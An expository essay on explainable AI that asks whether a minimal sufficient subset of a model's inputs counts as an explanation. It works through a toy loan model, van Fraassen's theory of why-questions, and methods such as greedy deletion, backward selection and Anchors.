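# What counts as an explanation of a machine-learning model, and whether a sufficient subset of its inputs is one

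## Machine-learning models, explanations and the sufficient subset

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a learned model gave a particular output. A learned model is a function that a computer fits to past examples, rather than a series of steps that a programmer wrote. One common way to explain an output is to name a few inputs whose values are enough to determine it. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that its model rejected the loan application because of a low income and the lack of a guarantor, and that nothing else on the form could have changed the result. Researchers can define such a set of inputs exactly and, for many models, compute it. Whether the set explains the output is less settled, and depends on what an explanation is and what the applicant wanted to know.

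### Classifiers and black boxes

A classifier is a model that sorts each case into one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Its input variables, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a pixel in an image, are called features. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers for past cases well enough. The numbers then stay fixed, and the classifier returns a class for any new case. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a classifier as assigning exactly one class to every possible combination of feature values, so in principle one could write the whole classifier out as a table. The table would have eight rows for three yes-or-no features and more than a billion for thirty.

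Nobody can read a table like that, and looking at the model's internal numbers doesn't help much. There may be millions of them, all interdependent, and Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, conclude that the resulting function may well be too complex for people to comprehend. A three-line rule can be just as opaque to a loan applicant if the lender keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to follow or if it is proprietary.

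### A loan model, with Ana and Ben

A toy model small enough to check by hand makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. A lender's model receives four features: income (high or low), repayment record (clean or not), whether the applicant has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not), and age. It approves an application if

(high income AND clean record) OR guarantor

and refuses it otherwise. Age arrives with the form and has no effect on the output.

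| Applicant | Income | Record | Guarantor | Output | Smaller sets of features that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | high | clean | yes | approve | guarantor alone; income and record together |
| Ben | low | clean | no | refuse | income and guarantor together |

Take Ana first. Hold her guarantor in place and change anything else, and the model still approves. Her high income and clean record do the same job without the guarantor. She has two separate routes to approval, so losing her guarantor would have made no difference to her. Ben's case has only one such set. His low income does not settle the matter alone, since a guarantor would have rescued him, and his lack of a guarantor does not settle it either, since a high income on top of his clean record would have been enough. Together the two facts guarantee refusal whatever his record and his age. (Ignatiev and colleagues happen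 to use the same rule as their running example, and for the input that corresponds to Ben they find the same single set.)

### What does the explaining, and where it comes from

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the terms "explanandum" and "explanans" from philosophers of science. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans is what someone offers to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim used both terms for sentences in 1948. The explanandum was a sentence describing the phenomenon, and the explanans was a class of sentences accounting for it. In Ben's case, the explanandum is that the model refused his application, and a candidate explanans is that his income is low and he has no guarantor.

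A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which usually feeds the model altered inputs and records how the output changes. A self-explaining model is trained to produce an explanation along with each output. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025), for example, describes networks trained to return a class together with a score for every feature, and the features that score above a threshold form the explanation. A language model that states its reasons in words also supplies its own explanation, but the words are not guaranteed to match the computation. Neither kind of explanation is needed for a model like the lender's once its rule is public, because people can read the rule.

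Outside explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not accurately describe what the model did. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict re-offending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the system's scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A second model can match the first one's outputs quite well while relying on different features. At the lender, if older applicants more often have guarantors, a second model that uses only age might predict many approvals correctly, but "approved because of age" would still be false if the lender's model does not use age.

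Rudin also argues more broadly that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. This is a good argument against simplified copies of a whole model, but it is weaker against a statement about one output. For example, "Ana's guarantor was enough" is exactly true of the loan model without being close to a copy of it.

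### Three ways to explain one output

Feature attribution gives each feature a number meant to measure its contribution to the output. The best-known numbers are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of a widely used method called SHAP. A simplified version for Ana starts from an imaginary applicant with a low income, a bad record and no guarantor, whom the model refuses. We give this applicant Ana's features one at a time and note which addition turns the refusal into an approval. Income, record and guarantor can be added in six orders. The guarantor changes the result in four of them, income in one and the record in one, so the guarantor scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each. Age never changes the result, so it scores zero. The scores add up to one, which is the difference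 between refusal (0) and approval (1). For Ben, the same calculation gives every feature zero, because the model refuses both him and the imaginary applicant. To get informative numbers for Ben, we have to start from an applicant the model approves.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the same applicant at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they stress that several different counterfactuals may serve a person better than the single closest one. Ben has two short counterfactuals, since either a high income or a guarantor would have got him the loan. A contrastive subset is the set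 of features that would have to change, without their new values, so Ben's contrastive subsets are income alone and guarantor alone. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people like Ben understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires laying out the model's internal logic.

A sufficient subset is a set of features that, held at their actual values, keeps the output the same while the other features vary. A counterfactual instead identifies changes that would alter the output. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) points out that anyone who shares the feature values in a sufficient subset will receive the same decision, so every other applicant with a guarantor will get the same decision as Ana. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three ways to treat the remaining features: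 giving them fixed stand-in values, sampling their values, or requiring the same output for every value in a stated range. The sets in the table meet the last requirement, which is the strictest.

The whole application form is always sufficient but usually useless as an explanation, so researchers look for a minimal sufficient subset, one that stops being sufficient if any input is removed. Ana's guarantor and age together are sufficient but not minimal, because the guarantor alone is sufficient. A minimal subset need not be the smallest. Ana's income and record form a minimal subset because neither is sufficient without the other, even though the guarantor alone is a smaller one. Minimal subsets are also called "abductive explanations" or "prime implicants", but the terminology is inconsistent. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, lists "sufficient reason"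 as a name both for any sufficient subset and for minimal ones only. Bassan and colleagues use "minimal sufficient reason" to mean the smallest sufficient subset, so anyone given a "minimal" explanation should ask which sense is meant.

### A field without an agreed definition

Researchers disagree about what kind of thing an explanation is. For Lundberg and Lee, it is a simpler model that approximates the original. For Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, it is the process that produces the explanans: a heatmap over an image is the explanans, and the algorithm that generates it is the explanation. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of the model in some language, for an audience and for a purpose. Ignatiev and colleagues equate explanations with minimal sufficient subsets. Researchers also disagree about the explanandum.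 Paterakis and Castellani (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, take it to be the model, while Dembinsky and colleagues include the model's prediction. For most post hoc methods, Rudin prefers the term "summaries of predictions" to "explanations".

These definitions give different answers in the loan case. "Ana has a guarantor" is an explanation under Ignatiev and colleagues' definition. It hardly qualifies as a simplified model, since it yields no prediction for anyone without a guarantor. Under the definition that mentions an audience and a purpose, whether it is an explanation depends on who is asking and why.

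Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure how much attention researchers pay to such questions. Their paper, whose ten authors include Rudin, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and states that there is no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. They searched by keyword for papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024 at three leading conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged which papers were about the subject, leaving 617, and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed to do. About 77% proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, and 11% reported a study with human users.

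They also surveyed 43 people who work with these methods. Nine used only models that people can read directly, and were excluded from the main results. Among the remaining 34, feature attribution was the most used method, with 24 people using 16 techniques between them. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked correctness, and five of them assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Ease of use or good documentation influenced the choice of method for 18 respondents, and rigorous research backing did so for ten.

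The paper reports a hand check of 25 of the language model's more than 12,000 answers, which agreed with 22 of them. That suggests an error rate of around 12%, which is large when the quantity of interest is itself 11%, and 25 checks are too few to estimate it precisely. The questions cover only what papers claim, not whether the claims hold up. The published averages also include ICLR 2025, which is outside the stated years, though leaving it out still gives 11% for both definitions and user studies. More seriously, the sample omits conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, as the paper acknowledges. The survey of practitioners had only 34 respondents, 24 of whom work in academia, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

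Even if few papers define explanation, the field could still have a consensus, because a paper can rely on an earlier paper's definition without restating it. Physicists, for example, do not define energy in every article. But the published definitions of explanation are incompatible with one another, which rules out a consensus, and this evidence does not depend on the language model's accuracy.

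Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, building methods before anyone had said what the methods were for. They acknowledge that deep learning also advanced ahead of its theory and did very well, but argue that it had a clear signal of success in measurably better predictions, which explainability lacks. This seems right, but is complicated by their own finding that 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They suspect that satisfied users were more likely to respond, and cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Self-reported help is therefore a poor signal of success, though not obviously a worthless one.

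Part of their complaint doesn't apply to the sufficient subset, because once someone fixes how the other features may vary, its definition is exact and anyone can test a proposed set against it. But an exact definition doesn't establish whether "low income and no guarantor" answers the question Ben asked, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want anyone who proposes a method to specify what it explains and to whom.

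### Judging an offered explanation

Someone who has to judge such an explanation, whether a regulator, a loan officer or Ben himself, can begin by writing down the question and who is asking it. They can then find the subset, check that it suffices and in which sense, and compare it with the main philosophical accounts of explanation. These treat an explanation as an argument from a law, a statement of causes, an answer to "why this rather than that?", or something that depends on the asker's interests. A subset that does well on one account may fail on another. Even a correct subset can leave a false impression, so they also look for ways this one might. Finally, they can test what the recipient has understood, for instance by asking Ben what the model would do with a different application.

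## Stating what is to be explained, and to whom

When Ben asks "Why was I refused?", he may want any of at least four things explained. He may want to know why the model returned "refuse" for his form, how it treats applicants in general, or why training produced this model rather than one that refuses fewer people. Or he may be asking about the world outside the model. The lender presumably refuses people it expects not to repay, and Ben may want to know why anyone expects that of him.

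"Low income and no guarantor" is a reasonable answer to the question about the output. It explains little of the model's general behaviour, because it leaves out that a bad record can also lead to a refusal, so Ben needs the whole rule to understand that. To find out why the model has that rule, someone has to look at the past loans, where perhaps nearly every borrower with a guarantor repaid. Neither the rule nor the subset explains why people with low incomes default. If Ben would have repaid, there is no default to explain, but the refusal still has an explanation.

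The same difference between explaining a model and explaining the world arises in science. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that researchers who use a model to predict, say, the shapes of proteins ultimately want to understand proteins. Explaining the model is a means to that end, and it can help if it uncovers a method of prediction that the researchers can use themselves.

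Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, divides the questions more finely. Nora, a competent candidate, applies for a job, and a hiring algorithm recommends rejecting her. She could ask about the algorithm's training data, its learning process, its internal design, the choice of which facts about her to measure, or which of the measured facts the rejection depended on. Kasirzadeh finds that most research has dealt with the internal design and the measured facts. The choice of what to measure is easy to overlook in Ben's case too. His form records income as "high" or "low", with no space for a better-paid job that starts next month. A sufficient subset can contain only features that the lender chose to collect.

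The lender's decision may also differ from the model's output. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, follows Kieron O'Hara in saying that models have no decision-making power of their own, because administrators choose how to act on the models' outputs. If a loan officer can overrule the model, the explanation in the refusal letter needs to mention the officer.

### Explanations as answers to why-questions

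The philosopher Bas van Fraassen based a general theory of explanation on differences like these. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), he holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express many why-questions. Three things determine which one somebody is asking.

The topic is the proposition the question is about. In "Why is this conductor warped?", the topic is that the conductor is warped. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The asker may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape. The relevance relation fixes what sort of reason the asker wants. The asker might want the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible (such as a magnetic field), or the function a warped conductor serves in the power station.

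Van Fraassen writes a question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, with topic P, contrast class X and relevance relation R. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It asserts that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. The word "because" adds only that A bears the relation R to P and X. The account does not require A to cite a cause or a law, so an asker who wants a cause must specify a causal R.

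Van Fraassen uses this to address an old puzzle. The height of a tower and the length of its shadow can each be calculated from the other, yet only calculating the shadow from the height seems to explain anything. In van Fraassen's story, a housemaid claims that the tower's owner murdered the woman he loved, then built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In her account, the shadow explains the height, because the question is now about the owner's motive.

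Ben's four words can express all of these:

| Who asks | Topic | Contrast class | Relevance relation | An answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who still wants a loan | the model refused Ben | it refused him; it approved him | changes that would reverse the result | he has no guarantor, and one would have been enough |
| Ben, who has met Ana | the model refused Ben | it refused Ben; it refused Ana | differences between their forms that matter to the model | Ana has a high income and a guarantor, and Ben has neither |
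| An engineer looking for a bug | the model refused Ben | it refused him; it approved him | steps in the computation | neither side of the "or" in the rule came out true |
| An engineer planning to retrain | the model refuses low earners without guarantors | it refuses them; it approves them | facts about the training data | few such borrowers repaid |
| An auditor | the lender lets the model refuse people like Ben | it lets the model refuse them; it sends them to a loan officer | reasons that would justify the practice | they default too often for the lender's limit on losses |

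(The last two answers assume facts about past loans and lending policy that the toy model doesn't specify.) The first three questions are all about the output, so knowing that Ben is asking about the output isn't enough to identify his question.

A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true, that everything else in its contrast class is false, and that at least one relevant proposition is true. Ben can't sensibly ask why the model refused him rather than his neighbour if it refused the neighbour as well. If he asks what it was about his age that led to the refusal, anyone who knows the rule can see that the question has no true answer, so in van Fraassen's terms it does not arise. The right response is to correct him by denying one of the question's presuppositions. Software that always returns a subset of features never does this, so Ben would get "low income and no guarantor"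 and might go on suspecting his age.

Van Fraassen is less confident about the last part of the theory, which covers how to evaluate answers. One test is how probable A is, given what everyone involved accepts. Another is how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives. For this second test, the judge must set aside the knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise its probability would already be 1 and no answer could raise it. An answer does best if, together with the remaining background knowledge, it implies the topic and rules out every alternative. A weaker answer can still do well by raising the topic's probability relative to the alternatives. In van Fraassen's illustration, the topic's own probability falls from 0.099 to 0.090, but nine alternatives that were equally probable drop to about 0.00001, leaving the topic far more probable than any of them.

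The remaining test compares answers with one another. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men overall because they tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Within each department, the rates were about the same. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, learning that she is a woman does not change her probability of rejection. "She applied in history" therefore screens off "she is a woman" and is the better answer to why she was rejected.

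A sufficient subset does well by these standards, but a minimal one does no better than a larger one. If the background knowledge includes the lender's rule but not the rest of Ben's form, "low income and no guarantor" implies refusal and rules out approval. No answer could do better, but Ben's whole form does equally well. Comparing the answers doesn't separate them either, because van Fraassen prefers one answer to another only when it screens off the other and is not screened off in return. Any two sufficient subsets screen each other off, since each makes the other redundant. Ana's guarantor therefore ties with her guarantor and age together. If a minimal subset is the better explanation, the reason has to come from the relevance relation.

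### Whether anything can count as relevant

The theory therefore depends heavily on R, and the best-known objection to it is that van Fraassen puts no limits on R. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that almost anything can then explain almost anything. In their example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the planets then counts as a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon think the proper response is to reject the question, because current science recognises no such influence. They argued that van Fraassen must either accept such results or constrain R, and that constraining R would mean admitting that theories have some objective virtue beyond fitting the observable phenomena, which his empiricism denies.

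Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this misreads the theory, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines the candidate factors, and the context determines which of them are explanatorily relevant. Suppose one person in a study group developed lung cancer, and someone asks for an explanation in terms of smoking histories. A colleague can't dismiss the question on the grounds that a tarot reader said smoking was irrelevant; only a scientific theory would justify that. On the dilemma, Lloyd and Anderson say that people can judge objective relevance only through current theories, so van Fraassen and the critics will accept and reject the same explanations in practice.

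This seems a good answer to the astrology case, and the constraint is even easier to supply for questions about a model's output, because the model determines which features can affect the result. Ben's age can't be a reason he was refused, however much he cares about it. Wesley Salmon had hoped to add to van Fraassen's account what Peter Railton called an ideal explanatory text, a complete statement of everything objectively relevant, from which people select what they need in a given conversation. The one-line rule comes close to being such a text for the lender's model, though nobody has one for Kennedy's death.

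But the rule does not settle which kind of dependence to report. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, describes an applicant whom an automated system refuses a loan. The explanation given is that the applicant's employment contract is too short, but the system would have refused this person anyway on grounds of ethnicity. McDonnell's remedy is to ask "Why rejected rather than accepted?", since the short contract can't then be the whole answer if a longer one would not have brought acceptance. Yet if the short contract was enough for refusal, it also implies "rejected" and excludes "accepted", so it rates as highly as possible on van Fraassen's criteria for the same contrast. The disagreement is about R, and specifically whether the relation is to what was enough for the result or to what would have changed it. Anyone judging an explanation therefore has to write down the relation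 as well as the contrast.

Other papers give context a smaller role. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the view that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast that the context selects. *A communication-first account of explanation* considers only causal explanation and uses a theory of conversation to work out why some causal answers are better than others.

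### Different explanations for different purposes

Pluralists about explanation hold that there are several legitimate kinds, each with its own standard of success. Yao distinguishes four for AI. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, explication makes an output understandable, expectation explanations give stable generalisations about what the model does, and role explanations justify using the model in its social setting. They differ in where the asker could intervene. A developer might change the network, while a regulator might change whether anyone may use it. None of the four replaces another, so even if a subset of inputs makes Ben's refusal understandable, the lender still has to justify using the model.

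A pragmatist goes further and judges how good an explanation is by its purpose. Boge discusses a formula of this type, that researchers should explain some topic to some stakeholder, and objects that it captures only the immediate aim. The ultimate aim depends on the setting. Attendees at one conference were asked to choose between an operation by a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and one by a robot that nobody could question or understand, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. Explaining the robot might persuade patients to accept the safer operation, so the ultimate aim would be to save lives. In a dispute over hiring, it would be to establish who is responsible.

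A soothing falsehood might also persuade patients. Van Fraassen's way of grading answers gives only partial protection against this. It rules out answers that contradict accepted background knowledge, but patients may know too little about the robot for a falsehood to contradict anything they accept. Yao treats accuracy and understanding as separate requirements, so we can choose among true answers according to the explanation's purpose without accepting false ones.

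Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, turn van Fraassen's theory into a design procedure. The user first specifies the relevance relation R, and the designer then looks for an algorithm that produces answers satisfying it, or argues that none is feasible. For example, a chemist who uses a neural network to classify molecules might want to see a relevant piece of the molecule. R is then the substructure relation. Naik and Turán concede that it may be hard to get people to state R. They also simplify the contrast to "why this output and not something else", although the user may care which alternative is meant.

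### What people mean when they ask why

People rarely state the contrast when they ask why. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he reportedly answered that that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how people work out the missing alternative, or foil, using 15 short vignettes, three versions each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window, and the versions vary who wants cooler air and whether the air conditioning would work better. "Why did Sally open the window?" could then mean why Sally rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she chose the window rather than the air conditioning.

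Two hundred people took part, in four groups of about 50. The first group picked the foil that the questioner had in mind. The second said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The third and fourth groups knew what she did. The third chose the alternative closest to it, and the fourth chose what could have happened instead. The fourth group's judgement, which the researchers call hindsight expectation, matched the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 45 answer options, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation.

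The ranking also held in a second analysis that modelled individual choices. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the two kinds of expectation correlated at 0.86 and there were only five scenarios. A bigger problem for Ben's case is that participants were told to assume the questioner knew everything they knew, whereas Ben knows far less than the lender. A loan officer who has the rule in mind when imagining what could have happened instead may well settle on a foil that never occurred to Ben.

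Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, drawing 50 answers per vignette. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice of foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in ten, Mistral-7B's in six and Qwen2.5-7B's in five. All four models are behind the state of the art, so these scores are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Still, the researchers' advice to state the foil explicitly takes little effort to follow.

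Expectations matter partly because people tend to ask why when something surprises them. *Empathy in Explanation* (2025) models this formally. If m is the asker's picture of the world and e is the event, then Pr(e | m), the probability of the event on that picture, is far below 1. The explainer infers m from the question and favours an explanation that would make e probable once the asker has taken it in. Suppose Ben expected approval because he has always repaid his debts. He needs to hear that a clean record counts only alongside a high income. His only minimal sufficient subset leaves out his record, so he wouldn't learn this from it.

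Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from the counterfactual explanation and argue that a good explanation must also take account of the listener's prior belief in each fact it could offer. Ben already knows that he earns little and has no guarantor, so repeating these facts adds little, even though changing either would have got him the loan. But suppose he had named a guarantor and a clerk had failed to enter the name. "Your form shows no guarantor" would then be news to him, and grounds for a complaint. The model, the recorded form and the sufficient subset are identical in the two cases, so no calculation that uses only the model and the form can find the better explanation. This definition is hard for a lender to apply when it sends out thousands of letters, because it doesn't know what each recipient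 believes.

Mahon and colleagues also use their definition to examine why the outputs of large language models are hard to explain well. Both parts of the definition are difficult to apply. A loan form has four entries to vary, while a prompt may have hundreds of words, each replaceable in many ways, and it is often unclear when two passages of text count as different outputs. The facts that made the difference to the output may also be details of wording about which the user had no beliefs.

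*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) adds a separate difficulty, which is that a chat assistant placed on top of a clear rule can hide the rule from the people using it. In its example, a clinic gives priority to patients who score at least two on a simple scale, and later adds a chat assistant. Dana asks the assistant what would happen if only one blood result changed from elevated to normal. It replies that this depends on the overall picture, and that it would still lean towards priority. The scoring rule gives a definite answer that Dana can check, but the assistant's reply does not tie the change to a definite effect.

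### The question that a sufficient subset answers

A sufficient subset answers the same question whoever is asking. Write M for the model, x for the input, c for the class that M returned, and D for the range of inputs under consideration. In van Fraassen's terms, the question behind a minimal sufficient subset is:

- **Topic:** M returned c for x.
- **Contrast class:** M returned c for x; M returned some other class for x.
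- **Relevance relation:** a statement is relevant if it gives the actual values in x of a set S of features, M returns c for every input in D that has those values, and no feature can leave S without breaking that guarantee.

Which entries on this form are together enough, with none unnecessary, for this model to return this class rather than any other, whatever values the remaining entries take? The weaker senses of sufficiency change only the last condition, by using stand-in or sampled values for the remaining entries.

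The phrase "rather than any other" matters when a model has more than two classes. If the lender's model could also refer applicants to a loan officer, Ben might ask why it refused him rather than referring him. A subset that guarantees refusal rules out both referral and approval, and it may need extra features to rule out approval.

None of the people in the table asked this question, but Ana might if she were about to leave her job and wanted to know whether the model would still approve her. "Your guarantor is enough" would then be the answer she needs.

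## Finding a sufficient subset and checking that it suffices

Before telling Ana that her guarantor is enough, the lender has to check that this is true. The check takes a minute for a one-line rule, but for a neural network (a model built from layers of simple numerical units) it can take hours or be infeasible, and the lender may have to offer a subset it has only partly checked. The lender also has to decide what "enough" means, because a subset can pass one test of sufficiency and fail another.

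### Three tests of sufficiency

Write S for the features we hold at their actual values and R for the rest. Then (x_S, z_R) is an input that has the applicant's own values in S and values from some other input z in R. In this notation, Bassan, Eliav and Gur write the three senses of sufficiency already mentioned as follows:

- Baseline: M(x_S, z_R) = M(x) for one fixed input z, called the baseline.
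- Probabilistic: Pr[M(z) = M(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ 1 − δ, where z comes from a chosen distribution and δ is the share of exceptions we tolerate.
- Robust: M(x_S, z_R) = M(x) for every z in a chosen range D.

Each definition requires the user to make a choice. The baseline could be an average applicant or an all-black image. The distribution could be uniform or follow past applicants. D could contain every possible form, as it has for Ana and Ben so far, or only inputs where each remaining feature stays within a small distance ε of its actual value, which is the usual choice for images.

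These choices matter even for Ben. In the table, the weak baseline is an applicant with a low income, a bad record and no guarantor, and the strong baseline is the opposite on all three. Under uniform sampling, each value is equally likely.

| What we hold from Ben's form | Sufficient with weak baseline? | Sufficient with strong baseline? | Probability of refusal | Robustly sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
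| nothing | yes | no | 3/8 | no |
| no guarantor | yes | no | 3/4 | no |
| no guarantor, clean record | yes | no | 1/2 | no |
| low income, no guarantor | yes | yes | 1 | yes |

If we hold only his missing guarantor fixed, income and record can combine in four ways, and the model refuses three of them, so the probability of refusal is 3/4. That is sufficient if we tolerate 25% exceptions but not if we tolerate only 5%. Holding his clean record fixed as well lowers the probability to 1/2, because it excludes the applicants with bad records, all of whom the model would refuse. So holding more features fixed can make a subset worse under the probabilistic definition. This can't happen with robust sufficiency, because holding another feature fixed only removes inputs that we would have to check.

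An engineer who tests only baseline sufficiency could even conclude that no feature matters when all of them do. Suppose a model computes "a XOR b", which is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. It returns 0 on both the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), so the empty set is baseline sufficient for (1,1). But {a} isn't, because holding a at 1 and setting b to 0 gives 1. Robust sufficiency over all four inputs requires both features, since changing either one alone flips the output.

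### Minimal subsets and smallest subsets

The simplest way to find a minimal robust subset is greedy deletion. We start with the whole form, go through the features one at a time, and remove each one if the remaining features still guarantee the output.

Suppose we test Ana's features in the order age, income, record, guarantor. We can remove age because it has no effect. We can also remove income and record, because having a guarantor is enough for approval. We have to keep the guarantor, so the answer is {guarantor}. If we instead test the guarantor right after age, we can remove it, because her income and record together guarantee approval. We then have to keep both, so the answer is {income, record}.

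Greedy deletion gives {income, record} only if it tests the guarantor before the other two, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Nothing in the model or on Ana's form favours one order, so whoever writes the software decides, perhaps without noticing, which of two true statements Ana is given. The order makes no difference for Ben because he has only one minimal subset.

If we asked for the smallest sufficient subset, the answer in Ana's case would be the guarantor. But several subsets can tie for smallest, as happens with a type of function discussed in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). Suppose a model approves anyone who answers "yes" to at least 11 of 21 questions, and an applicant answers "yes" to all of them. Any 11 of those answers form a minimal sufficient subset, so there are 352,716 such subsets, all the same size.

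A fair test of an explainer therefore has to accept any of the minimal subsets. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) does this in an experiment where small language models query a hidden decision rule for up to 30 turns and then commit to a subset. It also compares each answer's size with that of the smallest sufficient subset. A larger answer may include unnecessary features, and a smaller one can't be sufficient.

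"Minimal" is also ambiguous. It can mean that removing any single feature makes the subset insufficient, or that no smaller set inside the subset is sufficient. The two definitions are equivalent for robust sufficiency, but not under the baseline test. In the XOR model, removing either a or b from {a, b} makes the subset insufficient, but removing both leaves the empty set, which is sufficient.

### Backward selection

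Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, gave an early method for baseline sufficiency that works on any model with a numerical score. The model makes the decision in question when the score reaches a threshold τ. Masking a feature means replacing it with its average value in the data. The method has three stages:

1. Mask each feature on its own and see what happens to the score. Permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the score highest, and repeat until every feature is masked.
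2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore features in reverse order, so that the last one masked comes back first. Stop when the score reaches τ. The restored features are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that whole subset and go through the first two stages again with what is left, until the remaining features can't reach τ.

The search keeps masking features after the score drops below τ because the score can recover later, and stopping early would then miss a smaller subset. This requires a number of model runs that grows with the square of the number of features. Finding one subset for a 784-pixel image takes about 300,000 runs, although many of them can run in parallel.

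The third stage would give Ana both of her subsets, whichever the method found first. But the method only returns subsets that don't overlap. For the applicant with 21 "yes" answers and a baseline of all "no", it would return one set of 11 and then stop, because the ten remaining answers are too few to suffice.

Ben would get no explanation if the baseline were the weak applicant, because the model refuses that applicant too. The same is true of the XOR model with baseline (0,0). Carter and colleagues defend this result by arguing that if even an average input gets the decision, it is hard to say what about this particular input was responsible. Their argument is reasonable for a model that flags rare events, but it is less convincing for a lender that refuses most applicants, because refusal is then both the default and the decision people most want explained.

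### Anchors and probabilistic subsets

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) aims for probabilistic sufficiency. An anchor is a rule such as "no guarantor and low income", and its precision is the proportion of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original input. The method builds rules by adding conditions and estimates their precision by sampling. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of the method, describes the default version as a search for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95. At each step, a sampling procedure called KL-LUCB keeps only a few high-precision candidates, so the final rule is an approximate solution. In Ben's case, "no guarantor" has a precision of only 0.75, so the method would have to add "low income".

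How often such subsets prove sufficient depends on the test. Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran Anchors on a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits, and the subsets Anchors found covered about 9% of the pixels on average. The output stayed the same for 97.5% of these subsets in the robust test, 91% in the probabilistic test, and only 16% in a baseline test that turned all other pixels black. For subsets found by backward selection, the figures in the same three tests were 98%, 91% and 46%.

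The "robust" test was the easiest to pass, probably because it let each remaining pixel move by only a small amount, a much milder change than turning most of the digit black. Robust sufficiency is the strictest kind only if its range of allowed values includes the baseline and everything the sampling could produce. The robust scores may also be too high, because the automated search for a damaging change can miss one. To judge a claim that a subset is "robustly sufficient", a reader therefore needs to know the range and how it was checked.

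Later work also tolerates exceptions but gives the user more control over the size of the subset. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe an approved loan applicant for whom a strict guarantee might need six conditions, including ones on citizenship and length of employment. If we allow only two, conditions on income and the ratio of debt to income might be enough, with 2% of matching applicants getting a different decision. This method fixes the number of features and minimises the exceptions, which is the reverse of what Anchors does.

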